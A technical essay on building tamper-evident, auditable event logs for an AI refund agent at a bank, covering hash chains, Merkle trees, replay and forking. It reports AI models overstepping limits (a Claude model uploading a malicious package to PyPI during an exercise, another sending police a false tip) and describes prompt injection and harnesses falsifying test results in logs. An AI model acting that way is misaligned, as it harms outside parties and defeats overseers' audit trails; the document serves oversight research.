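| 4417-2 | 10:12:02 | Complaint read; hash of its text | 4417-1 |
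| 4417-3 | 10:12:05 | Policy version 12 checked: $80 allowed | 4417-2 |
| 4417-4 | 10:12:09 | Payment requested: $80, customer's account, key 4417-A | 4417-2 and 4417-3 |
| 4417-5 | 10:12:11 | Payment sent: number 88213 | 4417-4 |

In Sharif's format, each record points to the one immediately before it, which gives the order of events but not their causes. For this refund, each event was caused by the one before it in nearly every case. But when an agent makes several tool calls at once, the previous record may belong to an unrelated call.

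The last pointer in the table is a fact, since the payment service returned number 88213 in response to that request. The pointers from 4417-4 are weaker because they record what the model had read before it requested the payment, and nobody can be sure which part of that mattered. Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian (2026) acknowledge the same limit in *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models*, where they say that audit trails can verify a sequence of events without showing that one caused another. The pointers are still useful because, if the complaint contained a planted instruction, an investigator could trace the payment back to the complaint in two steps.

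### Recording the request before the effect

The gateway records the payment's request and result separately in case it crashes between them. If it wrote only one event, after the payment, a crash before that write could leave no record of the $80. Databases avoid a similar problem with write-ahead logging, which records a change in a log before making it. *LogAct* (2026) applies this idea to agents.

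Sharif's example gets this wrong. Its record of the £500 transfer includes the outcome and the 890 milliseconds the transfer took, so a program could only have written it after the payment was over. No separate response follows the record.

Writing the request first still leaves the payment and the record of its result as two operations, and a crash can happen between them, as *L3M* (2026), a design for an agent runtime, acknowledges. A request without a recorded result can therefore mean that the gateway never sent it, that it got lost on the way, that the payment service is still working on it, or that the service paid and the reply got lost. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (2026) describes a harness that marks such a call "outcome unknown, check before repeating", which is much safer than marking it as failed. Sharif's draft has five possible outcomes, none of them "unknown". When a session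 crashes, monitoring software closes it with the outcome "failure", which could easily lead someone to pay again.

Xu (2026), in *Idempotency Is Not Recovery*, tested these situations by interrupting an agent's tool calls. In 200 cases where the system crashed and then replayed the action, the complete design repeated no effects, while each of two simpler designs repeated 117. The complete design included idempotency keys, a ledger of actions and a reconciliation step that queries the target system to find out what happened. A key like 4417-A prevents a second payment but doesn't show whether the first one went through. When Xu switched off only the reconciliation, there were still no duplicates, but in all 100 crashes known to have followed an effect, the system could not determine whether the effect had occurred.

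The complete design handled about a seventh as many actions as a "fail-open" version, which carries on when a safeguard fails. The bank would not notice the difference at 60 refunds an hour. Xu used constructed cases on single machines, so the counts are better evidence of which parts are necessary than of how often real agents crash.

The bank needs its own way to check a request with the payment service, because a tool's description rarely helps. In *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail*, Trofimov and Novikov (2026) examined 98,291 tools offered through the official Model Context Protocol registry. The standard labels gave only coarse hints and could not fully express the information a harness would need, such as whether an effect had occurred or could be undone. Once staff have the answer, they should record it as a new event that names the request, the result and the person who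 checked.

Whoever checks on an action with an unknown outcome should not check too soon, because the action can still complete later. The harness in *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* left commands running after a user pressed stop and after a timeout. It also treats an event as written once the operating system accepts it, which may be before it reaches the disk. For payments, the gateway should wait until the request is saved to disk before forwarding it, and should refuse to forward a request it cannot write.

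### Harness, gateway or receiving system

Most agents' records come from the harness. *Hearsay* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) audited 16 agent frameworks and found that the harness was the only writer in every one. The harness is a good place to record from because it handles everything the model reads and the model's full replies. But the record contains only what the harness's code saves. SWE-agent, a widely used harness for programming tasks, left some of the model's tool calls out of its records in 19 of 28 runs with one model. For instance, when the model sent several tool calls in one reply, the harness refused them, asked for a single call, and recorded neither the reply nor its refusal. The records looked orderly, and Dai and colleagues found the gaps only because they kept a second log outside the harness.

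Anthropic originally kept each agent's session log, harness and sandbox (the environment where the model's code runs) in one container, and lost the whole session if the container failed. Its Managed Agents service now stores the log outside both the harness and the sandbox, which lets a new harness resume the session after a crash. Because the harness still writes each event to the log, using a command called emitEvent, this arrangement protects the log more from crashes than from a faulty or compromised harness.

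Anthropic's log also serves as the agent's long-term memory. When a task outgrows the amount of text the model can read at once, the harness removes or summarises older material, but the log keeps the original and the harness can retrieve any part of it with getEvents. This can mislead an auditor, because the log may show that the agent read a customer's account number at 10:00 even though the harness had dropped that text by 11:00, when the model got the number wrong. Each model call should therefore have a record of which events or summaries the model received.

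A gateway records the exact inputs of every call that passes through it, and neither the model nor the harness can edit its records. It misses calls that the harness refused before they reached the gateway and anything sent by another route. Network rules have to block those other routes. Dai and colleagues did this for their second log. They confined each of 84 runs to a network whose only exit was their own logging service, and no outside connection succeeded.

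The receiving system has the best evidence of an action's effect. A payment service, for example, records whether the money moved, even when the request bypassed the gateway. *Notarized Agents* (2026) therefore has the receiving system issue a receipt for each action. But a payment service has no record of the policy check or of payments that the gateway blocked, and an agent that uses ten services leaves ten separate lists. A draft audit architecture at the IETF would have every participant write its own records and pass along shared information that links them. In the refund example, the payment service could link its record to the others by storing the identifier 4417-4 with the payment.

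An experiment by Dai and colleagues shows why a record of effects matters. They modified a harness to change a failing software test result to a passing one before it reached either the model or the log of the model's traffic. That log therefore recorded the false result. A separate log of the processes that ran still contained the test's real exit code, which revealed the change in all 11 runs where the test had failed.

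A bank that buys its agent may not control the harness. *ESAA-Conversational* (2026) copies events from commercial coding agents' own logs, which is convenient, but the copy will have the same gaps as the original. For the refund agent, the gateway should write the main log, and the payment service's list should be used to check it. The harness's record is mostly useful for finding bugs.

### Agents that only propose

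The gateway can also check and apply the agent's changes. *ESAA* (dos Santos Filho, 2026) describes a design for software projects in which the agent cannot write to files or to the log. The agent returns a structured proposal, such as a change to one file. An ordinary program called the orchestrator checks the proposal against a fixed format and a list of what that type of task allows. If the proposal fails, the orchestrator logs a rejection. Otherwise it applies the change, adds the events to the log and updates a task list computed from them. It then replays the log to check that the result matches the stored task list.

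dos Santos Filho tried this on a small website with 9 tasks and 49 events, and on a medical dashboard where four models completed 31 of 50 tasks in about 15 hours. In the second project, agents made six claims on tasks within one minute and the log kept them in order. The orchestrator rejected no proposals in either project. dos Santos Filho takes this as a sign that the strict format worked, but it also means that nobody observed the orchestrator stopping a bad proposal.

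A bank would need to change two details. The second project cut the event types from 15 to 5 and stopped logging file changes, on the grounds that readers could infer them. But an auditor wants to check those changes, and the replay would not reveal an altered file because it verifies only the task list. Dos Santos Filho states that the log should record an event before any irreversible effect, but the published procedure applies file changes before adding the events. Programmers can usually restore a file, so the order matters less for file changes than it would for a payment.

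A central program can also enforce limits that no single agent can check. *Provably Auditable and Safe LLM Agents from Human-Authored Ontologies* (Sterling, 2026) gives the example of two agents that share a budget of $100,000. One proposes spending $45,000 and the other $60,000, amounts that each fit the budget but together come to $105,000. If both agents must submit proposals to a program that tracks the total, it can accept one, refuse the other, and log which rule the refused payment would have broken. Sterling proves that such a program preserves its rules whatever the agents propose, even under prompt injection. The proof does not help if a rule is wrong, and Sterling recommends extra monitoring because real software has bugs.

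Refused actions are worth logging even though they were never carried out. If the refund agent suddenly starts proposing refunds of $900, something has gone wrong with it, and the bank can find out from the logged refusals before it loses any money.

### Approvals and waivers as events

If the agent's refund limit turns out to be too high, the bank will want to know who set it, but no tool call contains that information. Ojewale and colleagues describe an invented bank whose mortgage chatbot recommends an unsuitable product. Investigators need to know which version was live and who approved it, and in many organisations the answers are scattered across configuration files and e-mails.

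They propose recording such decisions as events in the same log as the technical ones. An *approval* authorises something, a *risk waiver* permits a temporary or limited exception to a normal control, and an *attestation* is a statement that something is true. Each event records the person responsible, the reason, the model or system it covers, any conditions, and the supporting documents. For the refund agent, an approval might set the $200 limit until the end of March, and a waiver might let the agent run for one week while the staff who normally review a sample of its refunds are away. A tester could attest that a new model version has passed the refund tests.

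Shared identifiers let software act on these events. Ojewale and colleagues suggest that high-risk systems could require a matching approval before any deployment, so the bank's software would not start a new version of the agent without one. Software can require the approver to give a reason, but it can't check whether the approver read the test results.

### Whether to keep the model's reasoning

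Many models write out some reasoning before they choose an action. Bindschaedler and colleagues leave it out of the log. They argue that reasoning varies between providers and model versions, that it raises privacy and intellectual property problems, and that a provider's contract may forbid logging it. Sharif's format allows a hash of the reasoning, which would let someone confirm that a saved copy was genuine but is no use if nobody saved one.

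The argument for keeping an agent's reasoning is that investigators need to know why the agent acted, and its reasoning may be the quickest way to tell whether it misread a policy or followed a planted instruction. Dai and colleagues provide some indirect support. Three AI models correctly named the fault in 74% to 91% of runs when given the harness's full record of a programming task, but in 17% or less when given only the final code. Those records also contained tool calls and results, so the agent's own text may have contributed little.

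In the same experiment, the three models overestimated the share of their evidence that rested on anything besides the agent's own words, by between 18 and 55 percentage points. A fluent explanation is easy to mistake for a confirmed fact, and human investigators may well make the same error.

The bank should probably keep the reasoning if its contract allows, but in a separate store with stricter access and a shorter retention period, linked to the log by event number. Investigators can use the reasoning to find leads, but they should not treat a statement in it, such as "the customer was clearly owed $80", as evidence that the statement is true.

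### Why an intact log can be incomplete

An unaltered log may still be missing events. Zhao proves this by comparing two possible histories. In one, an agent sends two emails, both with permission. In the other, it also sends a third without permission and does not log it. The log is identical in both cases, so someone who reads only the log cannot establish that every email had permission. Signatures and hash chains, which link each entry to the one before, do not help because they protect only the entries that someone wrote.

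A hash chain does not detect content that a harness omits or invents when it writes a record. Dai and colleagues added a hash chain to a real harness, then made the harness omit the model's reply from 14 records and add an invented sentence to another 14. All 28 records passed the chain's verification. Bindschaedler and colleagues exclude completeness from their goals because their recorder cannot log an action that never reaches it.

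The remedy is to compare the log with an outside record, such as the payment service's list, and look for both omissions (payments only on the list) and inventions (payments only in the log). Dai and colleagues compared harness records with their outside log this way, using rules fixed beforehand. They caught 64 of 66 alterations and wrongly flagged none of 84 unaltered records as containing inventions.

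A mismatch between records can have several causes. In a later part of Zhao's email case, the mail system shows four messages from the agent's account, but the agent's signed log contains only three. The agent may have sent the fourth outside its normal path, the log may have lost an entry, or a person may have used the same account. Only another record, such as one of which program connected to the mail system, could show which happened. The possibility that a person used the account is one more reason to give every agent its own.

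Disproving a claim about an agent takes much less evidence than supporting it. Suppose the bank tells its regulator that the refund agent never paid more than $200 without approval. A single $250 payment disproves this if the bank's list of approvals is complete and has no approval for that payment. To support the claim, the bank needs records of every payment the agent could have made and good evidence that the agent had no other way to pay.

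The outside record can also be incomplete. *Notarized Agents* warns that a service holding twenty matching receipts could hand over only ten, and those ten would still pass every cryptographic check. The bank's auditors should therefore obtain the payment service's full list for the period and search it themselves, instead of asking the service to pick out the refund agent's payments.

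## Making the event log hard to alter and easy to check

Comparing the log with outside records can reveal events missing from the log. The bank also has to protect logged events from later changes. An intruder might want to hide a theft, an administrator might want to hide a mistake, and the bank's managers might want its records to look better before a lawsuit. A measure that stops the intruder may not stop the managers, so the bank needs several layers of protection.

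### Permissions and write-once storage

The simplest layer of protection is to give only the gateway permission to add events and give nobody permission to change them. An administrator can usually get around this by changing the permissions.

Write-once storage prevents most administrators from altering or deleting the log. AWS's *Locking objects with Object Lock* describes Amazon's version, which an outside firm has assessed for use under SEC Rule 17a-4. The customer sets a retention period for each stored file and chooses between two modes. In compliance mode, nobody can overwrite or delete the file or shorten the period, not even the account's root user, who normally has full access. In governance mode, users with a special permission can still delete the file by including an override in the request. Amazon's web console includes the override by default, so an administrator with that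 permission could delete a protected log file by accident. The bank should use governance mode only to test its settings.

The only way to delete files locked in compliance mode is to delete the whole AWS account. The log should therefore have its own account, which the people who run the agent cannot close. An ordinary delete request appears to succeed but only adds a marker that hides the file, so investigators who can't find a log file should look for hidden versions before concluding that it is gone.

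This kind of storage locks whole files. If the gateway saves a new file every minute, someone who controls the gateway can still change the latest minute of events. The lock also doesn't help an auditor check whether a copy of the log received by some other route matches the original.

### A chain of three events

In a hash chain, each event includes the hash of the one before it, which lets the auditor check a copy of the log. The usual hash function, SHA-256, produces a 32-byte hash, and nobody knows a practical way to find different data with the same hash.

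The last three events for complaint 4417 might look like this, with invented four-character hashes in place of real ones.

| Event | Content | Previous event's hash | Its own hash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4417-3 | Policy version 12 checked: $80 allowed | 52d0 | a41c |
| 4417-4 | Payment requested: $80 | a41c | 7be2 |
| 4417-5 | Payment sent: number 88213 | 7be2 | c90f |

Suppose someone changes the $80 in the middle event, 4417-4, to $180. A checking program recomputes that event's hash and gets 1d58. Event 4417-5 still contains the original hash, 7be2, so the program reports a break between the two events. Deleting or moving the middle event would also cause a mismatch.

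However, the person who made the change can also run the hash function. They can write 1d58 into 4417-5 and recompute that event's own hash, which becomes e36a, and the chain will pass every check again. A longer chain adds little protection, since a computer can redo a million events in about a minute. The forgery is detectable only if someone else kept c90f, the original hash of the last event. Because the events are chained, that keeper needs only this one short hash instead of a copy of the whole log.

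*Cryptographic Support for Secure Logs on Untrusted Machines* (Schneier and Kelsey, 1998) describes a way to protect existing log entries with a secret key that changes after each entry. The logging machine and a trusted machine share a starting key. For each entry, the logging machine uses the current key to compute an authentication code, hashes the key to get the next one, and destroys the old key. An intruder who takes over the logging machine finds only the current key and cannot work out the earlier ones, so they cannot forge earlier entries. The trusted machine still has the starting key, so it can recompute the later keys and check every entry.

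The scheme suits devices that are often offline, such as the electronic wallets Schneier and Kelsey had in mind. They point out that a machine with a constant, reliable connection can instead send each entry to the trusted machine immediately. A bank's gateway has such a connection, so it should send its entries this way.

### Proving that one event is in the log

A hash chain is an inefficient way to prove that a single event is in the log. If the customer disputes her refund, the bank has to hand over every later event up to one whose hash she trusts. Crosby and Wallach, in *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging*, estimated that proving a random event in a log of 80 million events could take 800 MB of data with a hash chain, while their own design, based on a Merkle tree, needed 3 KB.

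A Merkle tree combines hashes in pairs. Certificate Transparency's *Verifiable data structures* gives an example with four records, whose hashes are A, B, D and F. The program hashes A and B together to get C, and D and F together to get G. It then hashes C and G together to get H, the single hash at the top, usually called the root. To prove that the second record is in the tree, the bank supplies the record, A and G. The auditor hashes the record to get B, combines it with A to get C, combines that with G, and checks that the result is H. The auditor does not see the contents of the other three records.

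The proof grows slowly because each level halves the number of hashes. With 100 events, pairing gives 50 hashes, then 25, 13, 7, 4, 2 and 1 (a leftover hash is paired with a copy of itself). The proof needs one 32-byte hash for each of these seven levels, or 224 bytes in total.

The Agent Flight Recorder, the system that Bindschaedler and colleagues built to log agents' actions, makes a separate tree for each batch of events and then links the batches:

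R_t = H(M_t ∥ R_{t−1})

Here M_t is the root of the tree for batch t, H is the hash function, and ∥ means concatenation. R_{t−1} is the linked root of the previous batch, or 32 zero bytes for the first batch. If someone removes batch 8, an auditor can no longer compute R_9, because that requires R_8. Each linked root therefore depends on every event so far, so the bank can commit to its entire log by giving an outsider its latest linked root, which is only 32 bytes. Bindschaedler and colleagues call this step anchoring.

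### When the end of the log disappears

An intruder can hide recent events without forging anything. If they delete 4417-4 and everything after it, the remaining events still form a valid chain, and nothing in the log shows that it was shortened. Only someone who has a copy of a deleted event, or a root that covers one, can detect the loss.

The time between published roots therefore matters. The refund agent produces about 300 events an hour, so a batch of 100 takes 20 minutes to fill. In that time the agent could pay 20 refunds worth up to $4,000, and an intruder could remove all trace of them from the log. The bank should close a batch every minute, even if it is empty, so that a missing root always means something is wrong. Someone outside the bank has to watch for missing roots, since the bank could delay publishing on purpose.

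A closing record helps show whether a finished run has been cut short. In Schneier and Kelsey's scheme, the machine writes a final entry and destroys its key, so a later intruder cannot make the log appear to end earlier. Sharif's format also has a closing record, which holds the number of records in the run. But it treats a run without one as a crash, so an intruder can cut off the end of a run and make it look like an ordinary failure. Staff should check every crashed run against the payment service's list.

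Crosby and Wallach argue that a log is not tamper-evident unless someone examines it. In their design, an auditor who kept yesterday's root can ask for a short proof that today's log still contains yesterday's events unchanged. According to AWS's *Validating CloudTrail log file integrity*, turning on validation for CloudTrail, Amazon's log of account activity, only starts the delivery of signed lists of hashes. The customer still has to run the validation, and AWS's own tool checks only the log files that appear in those lists.

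### Tests of the Agent Flight Recorder

Bindschaedler and colleagues tested how much each layer adds. They generated a synthetic log of 10,000 agent actions and tampered with it at ten positions, including the last two events, using edits, deletions, swaps and forks. A fork is a second version of the log that shares its beginning with the first. A company could, for example, show one version to the regulator and the other to a customer who is suing.

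| Attack | Plain log | Hash chain | Chain and Merkle trees | All layers, with published roots |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edit | 0% | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Deletion | 0% | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Reordering | 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Fork | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% |

There were no false alarms. The chain missed edits and deletions only at the last event, which has no later event to reveal the change. The Merkle trees caught these changes because the final batch had already closed. But the test log's 10,000 events filled exactly 100 batches of 100, whereas a real log nearly always ends with an unfinished batch.

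The table also overstates the protection offered by the methods in the middle columns. The simulated attacker edited an event but evidently left the later hashes alone, since the chain would otherwise have caught nothing. A competent attacker who controlled the storage would recompute those hashes and the roots. That would create a fork, and only the published roots detected forks. On their own, the chain and the trees will catch accidents and careless tampering, so the bank should treat them mainly as a way to make a published root useful.

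The layers add very little delay. Recording an event with all of them took a median of about 48 microseconds, compared with 20 for a plain log. Closing a batch took about 30 milliseconds, mostly to sign the transaction that publishes the root. Bindschaedler and colleagues also replayed five real runs of the programming agent SWE-agent, with a total of only 38 events, and the full system added about 14 microseconds per event. The replay tested speed, not tampering. Still, an agent usually waits seconds for its model to reply, so a delay thousands of times shorter won't matter.

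The full system also needs little storage, using 512 bytes per event compared with 272 for the plain log. Suppose a large bank has 200 agents that each carry out 5,000 actions a day, and it records one event per action. Those million daily events would take up 512 MB, or about 187 GB a year. Six years of records would take up 1.1 TB, which fits on one ordinary disk. Sharif estimates that records with many optional fields can reach 2,000 bytes, which would raise the annual figure to 730 GB. The refund agent alone would need about 1.3 GB a year. These figures exclude complaint texts and other documents that the bank keeps outside the log.

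### Where to publish the root

The bank can commit to a root in several ways, which differ mostly in whom a sceptical outsider has to trust. The costs in the table are Bindschaedler and colleagues' own ratings.

| Method | What happens to the root | Whom the outsider has to trust | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed digest | The bank or its cloud provider signs it | Whoever holds the signing key | Negligible |
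| Timestamping authority | An outside company signs it together with the time | That company | Low |
| Transparency log | An outside operator adds it to a public append-only log | The log's operator | Low |
| Public blockchain | Many independent computers store it | No single organisation, but the chain must keep running | Medium |

Every hour, AWS CloudTrail signs a digest file that lists the hashes of that hour's log files and includes the signature of the previous digest. The digests are good evidence in a dispute between the bank and a customer because AWS has no stake in the outcome. They would be much weaker evidence in a dispute with AWS, or if the bank held the signing key.

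A timestamp proves that a root existed by a certain time, but not that it was the only one. A dishonest bank could have two versions of its log timestamped and later produce whichever suited it. Publishing the roots makes this harder, because anyone who watches the bank's entries can see both roots. The bank can get much of the same benefit by sending each root to its external auditor and its regulator, who can compare what they received.

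Blockchain anchoring costs far more on some networks than on others. Bindschaedler and colleagues measured the computing fees for 100 transactions on a test network and converted them to dollars, assuming a price of $2,500 for ether, the currency used to pay the fees. Anchoring 100,000 events in batches of 100 events would cost $2.30 on a "layer 2" network, which bundles transactions and settles them on the main Ethereum blockchain, and $6,885 directly on Ethereum. For the bank with a million events a day, the daily cost would be $23 on the layer 2 network and almost $69,000 on Ethereum.

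At those prices each layer 2 root costs about a fifth of a cent, however many events it covers, so the bank could combine all 200 agents' events into one root a minute and pay about $3.30 a day. That would be cheaper than one root per 100 events and would still limit the unprotected part of the log to about a minute.

Bindschaedler and colleagues argue that only a public blockchain lets two organisations settle a dispute without agreeing beforehand on whom to trust. This is mostly right, but the outsider still has to know which blockchain account belongs to the bank, and the bank still has to produce the events. If the bank loses them, the root proves only that a log once existed. The researchers didn't test the other three methods, so their comparison is based on reasoning, not measurements.

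They consider a hash chain with write-once storage sufficient for internal audits. That is enough for most uses of the refund agent's log, such as finding out why the agent paid a particular complaint, as long as the staff under investigation don't control the storage. For disputes with customers or the regulator, the bank should add a timestamping authority or send its roots to an auditor whom both sides accept. A blockchain makes more sense when agents from many companies deal with each other and no such auditor exists. Ojewale and colleagues suggest another option for that situation, a shared ledger run by a neutral party.

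### False entries from a compromised recorder

The main limit of these methods, which Schneier and Kelsey stated at the outset, is that once an attacker controls the machine that writes the log, no cryptography can stop them from logging whatever they want. Suppose an intruder takes over the bank's gateway at 14:00. The intruder could then make it send $200 to their own account for every complaint and log an $80 refund to the customer. The false events would have correct hashes, and the bank would publish roots that cover them.

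Events from before 14:00 remain trustworthy if the bank had already sent their roots elsewhere. Investigators need to estimate when the break-in happened and treat every later event as unconfirmed. They should err toward an earlier time, because intruders often go unnoticed for a while. The payment service's list is again the best check, since the intruder would have to break into that system too to hide the $200 payments.

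The bank can also make the gateway harder to take over, mainly by keeping it small and running it on a different machine from the agent's harness. Bindschaedler and colleagues propose running the gateway in a trusted execution environment, a protected part of a processor that can prove to outsiders which program it is running. An auditor could then confirm that the gateway was running the approved software. They have not built this, and it would not protect against a bug in the approved software.

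### Erasing personal data from a permanent log

The GDPR's right to erasure does not cover everything in the refund agent's log. EU anti-money-laundering rules require banks to keep identification and transaction data for at least five years after the customer relationship ends, so a customer cannot have the record of the $80 payment erased before then. But the complaint's text might mention an illness or a divorce, and the bank has little reason to keep it once the complaint is settled.

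Sharif's format handles erasure by replacing the record with a "tombstone", which keeps the record's identifier and marks the content as deleted. This breaks the hash chain, because the next record contains the hash of the original. The tombstone therefore also stores the original hash, and checking programs are supposed to accept the break. But this lets anyone who can write a tombstone tamper with the log by removing an inconvenient record and giving privacy as the reason. Tombstones also don't work in write-once storage, where nobody can replace a record.

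The bank can avoid these problems by storing the complaint's text outside the log and keeping only its hash inside. The Flight Recorder also encrypts the separately stored content. If copies remain in locked storage or old backups after the bank deletes the text, the bank can destroy the encryption key to make them unreadable.

The Flight Recorder derives a key for each batch from a master secret, and a key for each event from the batch key. This lets the bank give auditors the keys for three events without exposing the rest. But deleting one event's key is not enough, because the program can derive it again from the batch key. Bindschaedler and colleagues therefore say that the bank must destroy or replace the batch key material. The master secret can regenerate the batch key, so the bank would have to destroy that secret too, after re-encrypting everything else that depends on it.

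For the refund agent, a separate random key for each complaint would be simpler. At 60 complaints an hour, the keys would take up only about 17 MB a year, and deleting one would not affect the others. The bank must keep the keys out of write-once storage and make sure deletions reach its backups.

It is still uncertain whether destroying a key legally counts as erasure. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national data protection authorities, addressed the question for blockchains in July in its *Guidelines 02/2025 on processing of personal data through blockchain technologies* (2026). The guidelines partly exclude systems that a single organisation runs for itself, as the bank would, but the EDPB notes that the same safeguards could be useful there.

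The EDPB holds that encrypted personal data is still personal data. It accepts that deleting the key makes the data unintelligible if the key hasn't already leaked, but only until someone breaks the encryption. It advises against putting personal data on a blockchain, even in encrypted or hashed form. Where some trace is necessary, it prefers to store the data elsewhere and record only a proof that it existed, such as a hash computed with a secret key. The secret key stops outsiders from recovering short inputs by guessing. Once the bank deletes both the text and the secret key, nobody should be able to link the remaining hash to the customer.

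A second set of EDPB guidelines may make this easier. According to Sidley's *EDPB Publishes Draft Guidelines on Anonymisation* (2026), the draft takes a "relative" approach, under which the same data can be personal for one holder and anonymous for another, depending on what each can realistically do with it. This approach follows a September 2025 ruling by the EU's Court of Justice. Under it, an encrypted complaint whose key no longer exists might count as anonymous. But the guidelines were still a draft, open for consultation until 30 October, when Inside Privacy's *EDPB Publishes Draft Guidelines on Anonymisation* (2026) reported on them. Bindschaedler and colleagues also do not claim that key destruction satisfies the law.

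The bank should therefore delete the encrypted text wherever it can and rely on key destruction only for copies it can't delete. It should also choose retention periods carefully, because nobody can shorten them in compliance mode. A locked copy that expires after a year is much easier to defend than one that lasts for decades, because someone may break the encryption in that time. The payment log can stay locked for longer, since the bank has to keep those records anyway.

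## Reconstructing and auditing what an agent did

Once the bank can trust its log, staff can use it to work out what happened in a run. An account balance is easy to reconstruct, because adding up the same entries always gives the same total. But a language model may answer the same request differently each time, so running the agent again doesn't reconstruct the original run. If the bank gave complaint 4417 to the refund agent again, the agent might check the policy twice or refuse the refund. It might also pay the customer a second $80.

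### Replaying a run with recorded answers

Recording the model's answers makes it possible to replay an agent's run without calling the model again. *The Log is the Agent* (Nakajima, 2026) describes ActiveGraph, open-source software that runs agents and treats the event log as the source of truth. For each model call, ActiveGraph computes a hash of the whole request, covering the instructions, messages, model name, tool definitions and required answer format. It logs the request with that hash, and then the model's response. In a replay, the agent's program builds the same request again, the hash matches, and ActiveGraph returns the recorded response. It handles tool calls the same way, matching them by tool name and a hash of the inputs.

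In a replay of complaint 4417, the program would receive the model's original request to pay $80 and then the payment service's original reply with payment number 88213, without running a model or moving any money.

The gateway's five events are not enough for this, because they leave out the model's full requests and responses. The bank would have to store those too, preferably by sending the model's traffic through a logging service outside the harness, as Dai and colleagues did. A log can easily miss part of a request. *L3M*, for example, adds short notes to each request to suit the particular model but doesn't log them, so nobody can rebuild the exact request from the log alone. Similarly, if the bank erases a complaint's text for privacy reasons, it can still prove that it paid $80, but it can no longer rebuild what the model read.

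The agent's program must also behave the same way each time it runs. If it puts the current time into a prompt, the replayed request will have a different hash and ActiveGraph won't find the recorded response. Developers are supposed to take times, random values and new identifiers from sources that ActiveGraph can reproduce, but nothing enforces this when they write the code. Strict replay finds violations later by rerunning the program, comparing each new event with the recorded one, and reporting an error at the first difference.

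Permissive replay, the default when ActiveGraph loads a run, calls the model again whenever a request doesn't match a recorded one, for example because somebody has edited a prompt. This is useful for developers, but it could give an auditor a mixture of old and new answers. A new answer could also contain a new payment request, for which the log holds no reply. The bank should use strict replay for audits, and should run either kind of replay on a machine that can't reach the payment service.

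ActiveGraph comes with a demonstration in which an agent researches three companies for an investor. The run produces 671 events, with 103 model calls and 48 tool calls. A reader can trace a statement in the finished memos, such as one company's revenue growth of 28%, back to the source document and the model call that produced it. Nakajima reports that two runs give identical logs, but the demonstration uses prerecorded responses even the first time, so the model's answers cannot vary. The demonstration is decent evidence that the software can trace a result to its origins, though a traceable result can still be wrong if the agent misread a document. It is no evidence that the agent works better, and Nakajima doesn't claim that it is.

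### Testing why the agent acted

A replay shows what the model chose but not why. Suppose a complaint contained a planted instruction and the agent then paid a stranger $200. The replay would show the instruction and the payment, but the agent might have paid for some other reason, such as misreading an account number.

ActiveGraph's forking feature branches a run at a chosen event, reuses the recorded responses up to that point, and then runs the agent live with the investigator's change. Changing a setting at step 150 of a 200-step run requires new model calls only from step 150 onwards. The bank could branch the run where the agent reads the complaint, remove the planted instruction, connect a simulated payment service and see what the agent does. One branch would prove little, since the model might have answered differently on a rerun even with the instruction left in. But if the agent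 paid the stranger in 46 of 50 branches with the instruction and in none of 50 without it, the instruction was almost certainly the cause.

Anthropic used this kind of test in September to investigate incidents in which Claude models broke into real organisations' systems during security exercises. The models' instructions said they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. In the worst case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the main public repository for Python software. The model kept writing that it was in a simulation, and in July Anthropic had largely accepted this as the explanation.

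Researchers then reran the model from just before it committed to the upload, adding stronger signs that the internet was real. The share of reruns in which the model wrote that the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, yet it went ahead about 45% of the time in both conditions. Its stated belief evidently had little influence on what it did. Anthropic now says that it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed from Claude's own words. (The model did give up its original upload route when a tool's output stated outright that the host was live on the public internet.)

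Reruns have weaknesses too. In the longer ones, another Claude model had to make up the outside systems' replies. Each rerun also began with the model's earlier steps in its context, which may have made it more likely to continue in the same direction. This effect seems strong, since a reminder of which systems were in scope stopped the model in 90% of reruns when it came immediately before the next action, but in only 40% when it came three turns earlier.

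### Four questions for the refund agent's log

Most audits don't need any of this. An auditor can answer many questions by looking up fields and following the pointers between events.

| Question | How to look it up | Answer for complaint 4417 |
|---|---|---|
| Who approved this payment? | Find the request, then any approval that covered its amount on that date | Nobody individually; policy version 12 allowed it, under the $200 limit a manager approved |
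| Which document influenced it? | Follow the "caused by" pointers back from the request | The complaint and the policy check |
| What did this credential touch? | Find every event that carries the token's identifier | Calls from this run and about 59 others between 10:00 and 11:00 |
| Which actions lack a result? | Find requests that no outcome event points to | None, because 4417-5 points to 4417-4 |

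The pointers show only what the model had read, but an auditor can follow them in both directions. If complaint 4417 turned out to contain a planted instruction, the auditor could start from the complaint and find every payment that followed from it. The auditor could also use the hash of the text to find exact copies in other complaints, but would have to search the texts to find reworded versions.

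Answering the credential question requires the gateway to record which token it added to each call. It should log an identifier and never the token itself, because anyone who can read the log could then use the token. The auditor should then run the same search on the payment service's list to catch payments that bypassed the gateway.

The search for missing results is worth running every few minutes, not only during audits. It should skip requests less than about a minute old, because many of those will still be waiting for a reply.

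Bindschaedler and colleagues used the Flight Recorder and its simulated incidents to measure how much structured fields help with such searches. They report precision, the share of returned results that are correct. The text search for a policy check returned 79 matches, only one of them correct, for a precision of 0.013. A text search for the delegation behind the harmful action matched all 13 delegation events, for a precision of 0.077. Searches by field had a precision of 1.0 in both cases and missed no correct results. The plain log could not connect the planted instruction to the harmful action, because its entries had no pointers.

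The test was very narrow, with single runs on synthetic logs and no outside investigator. The comparison was also slightly unfair to text search, because the text search used general words such as "guardrail" while the field search used the exact name of the rule. A text search for that name might have done much better. On an easier question, about which entry had pointed the agent at the wrong environment, text search returned two entries, one of which was right. Fields save an investigator some reading, but nobody has measured how much they save on a real incident.

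Even with good queries, a log can hold more entries than almost anyone would read. *Springdrift* (Brady, 2026) describes an agent that ran for one operator over 23 days. It kept append-only logs of every model call, tool call and safety decision, and the operator could open any decision and see everything beneath it. The agent also used these logs to diagnose faults in its own software. Brady rightly presents this as an illustration from a single case. In 19 days of operation, the main log grew to 24,035 entries, or more than 1,200 a day.

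### A false police tip that took 72 days to find

On 18 July 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved homicide. It was undergoing an evaluation in which it had to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic’s Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia crime website* (2026). Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* adds that, in the tip, the model claimed to have seen someone who matched the description near a street named on the page, although the page described no suspect.

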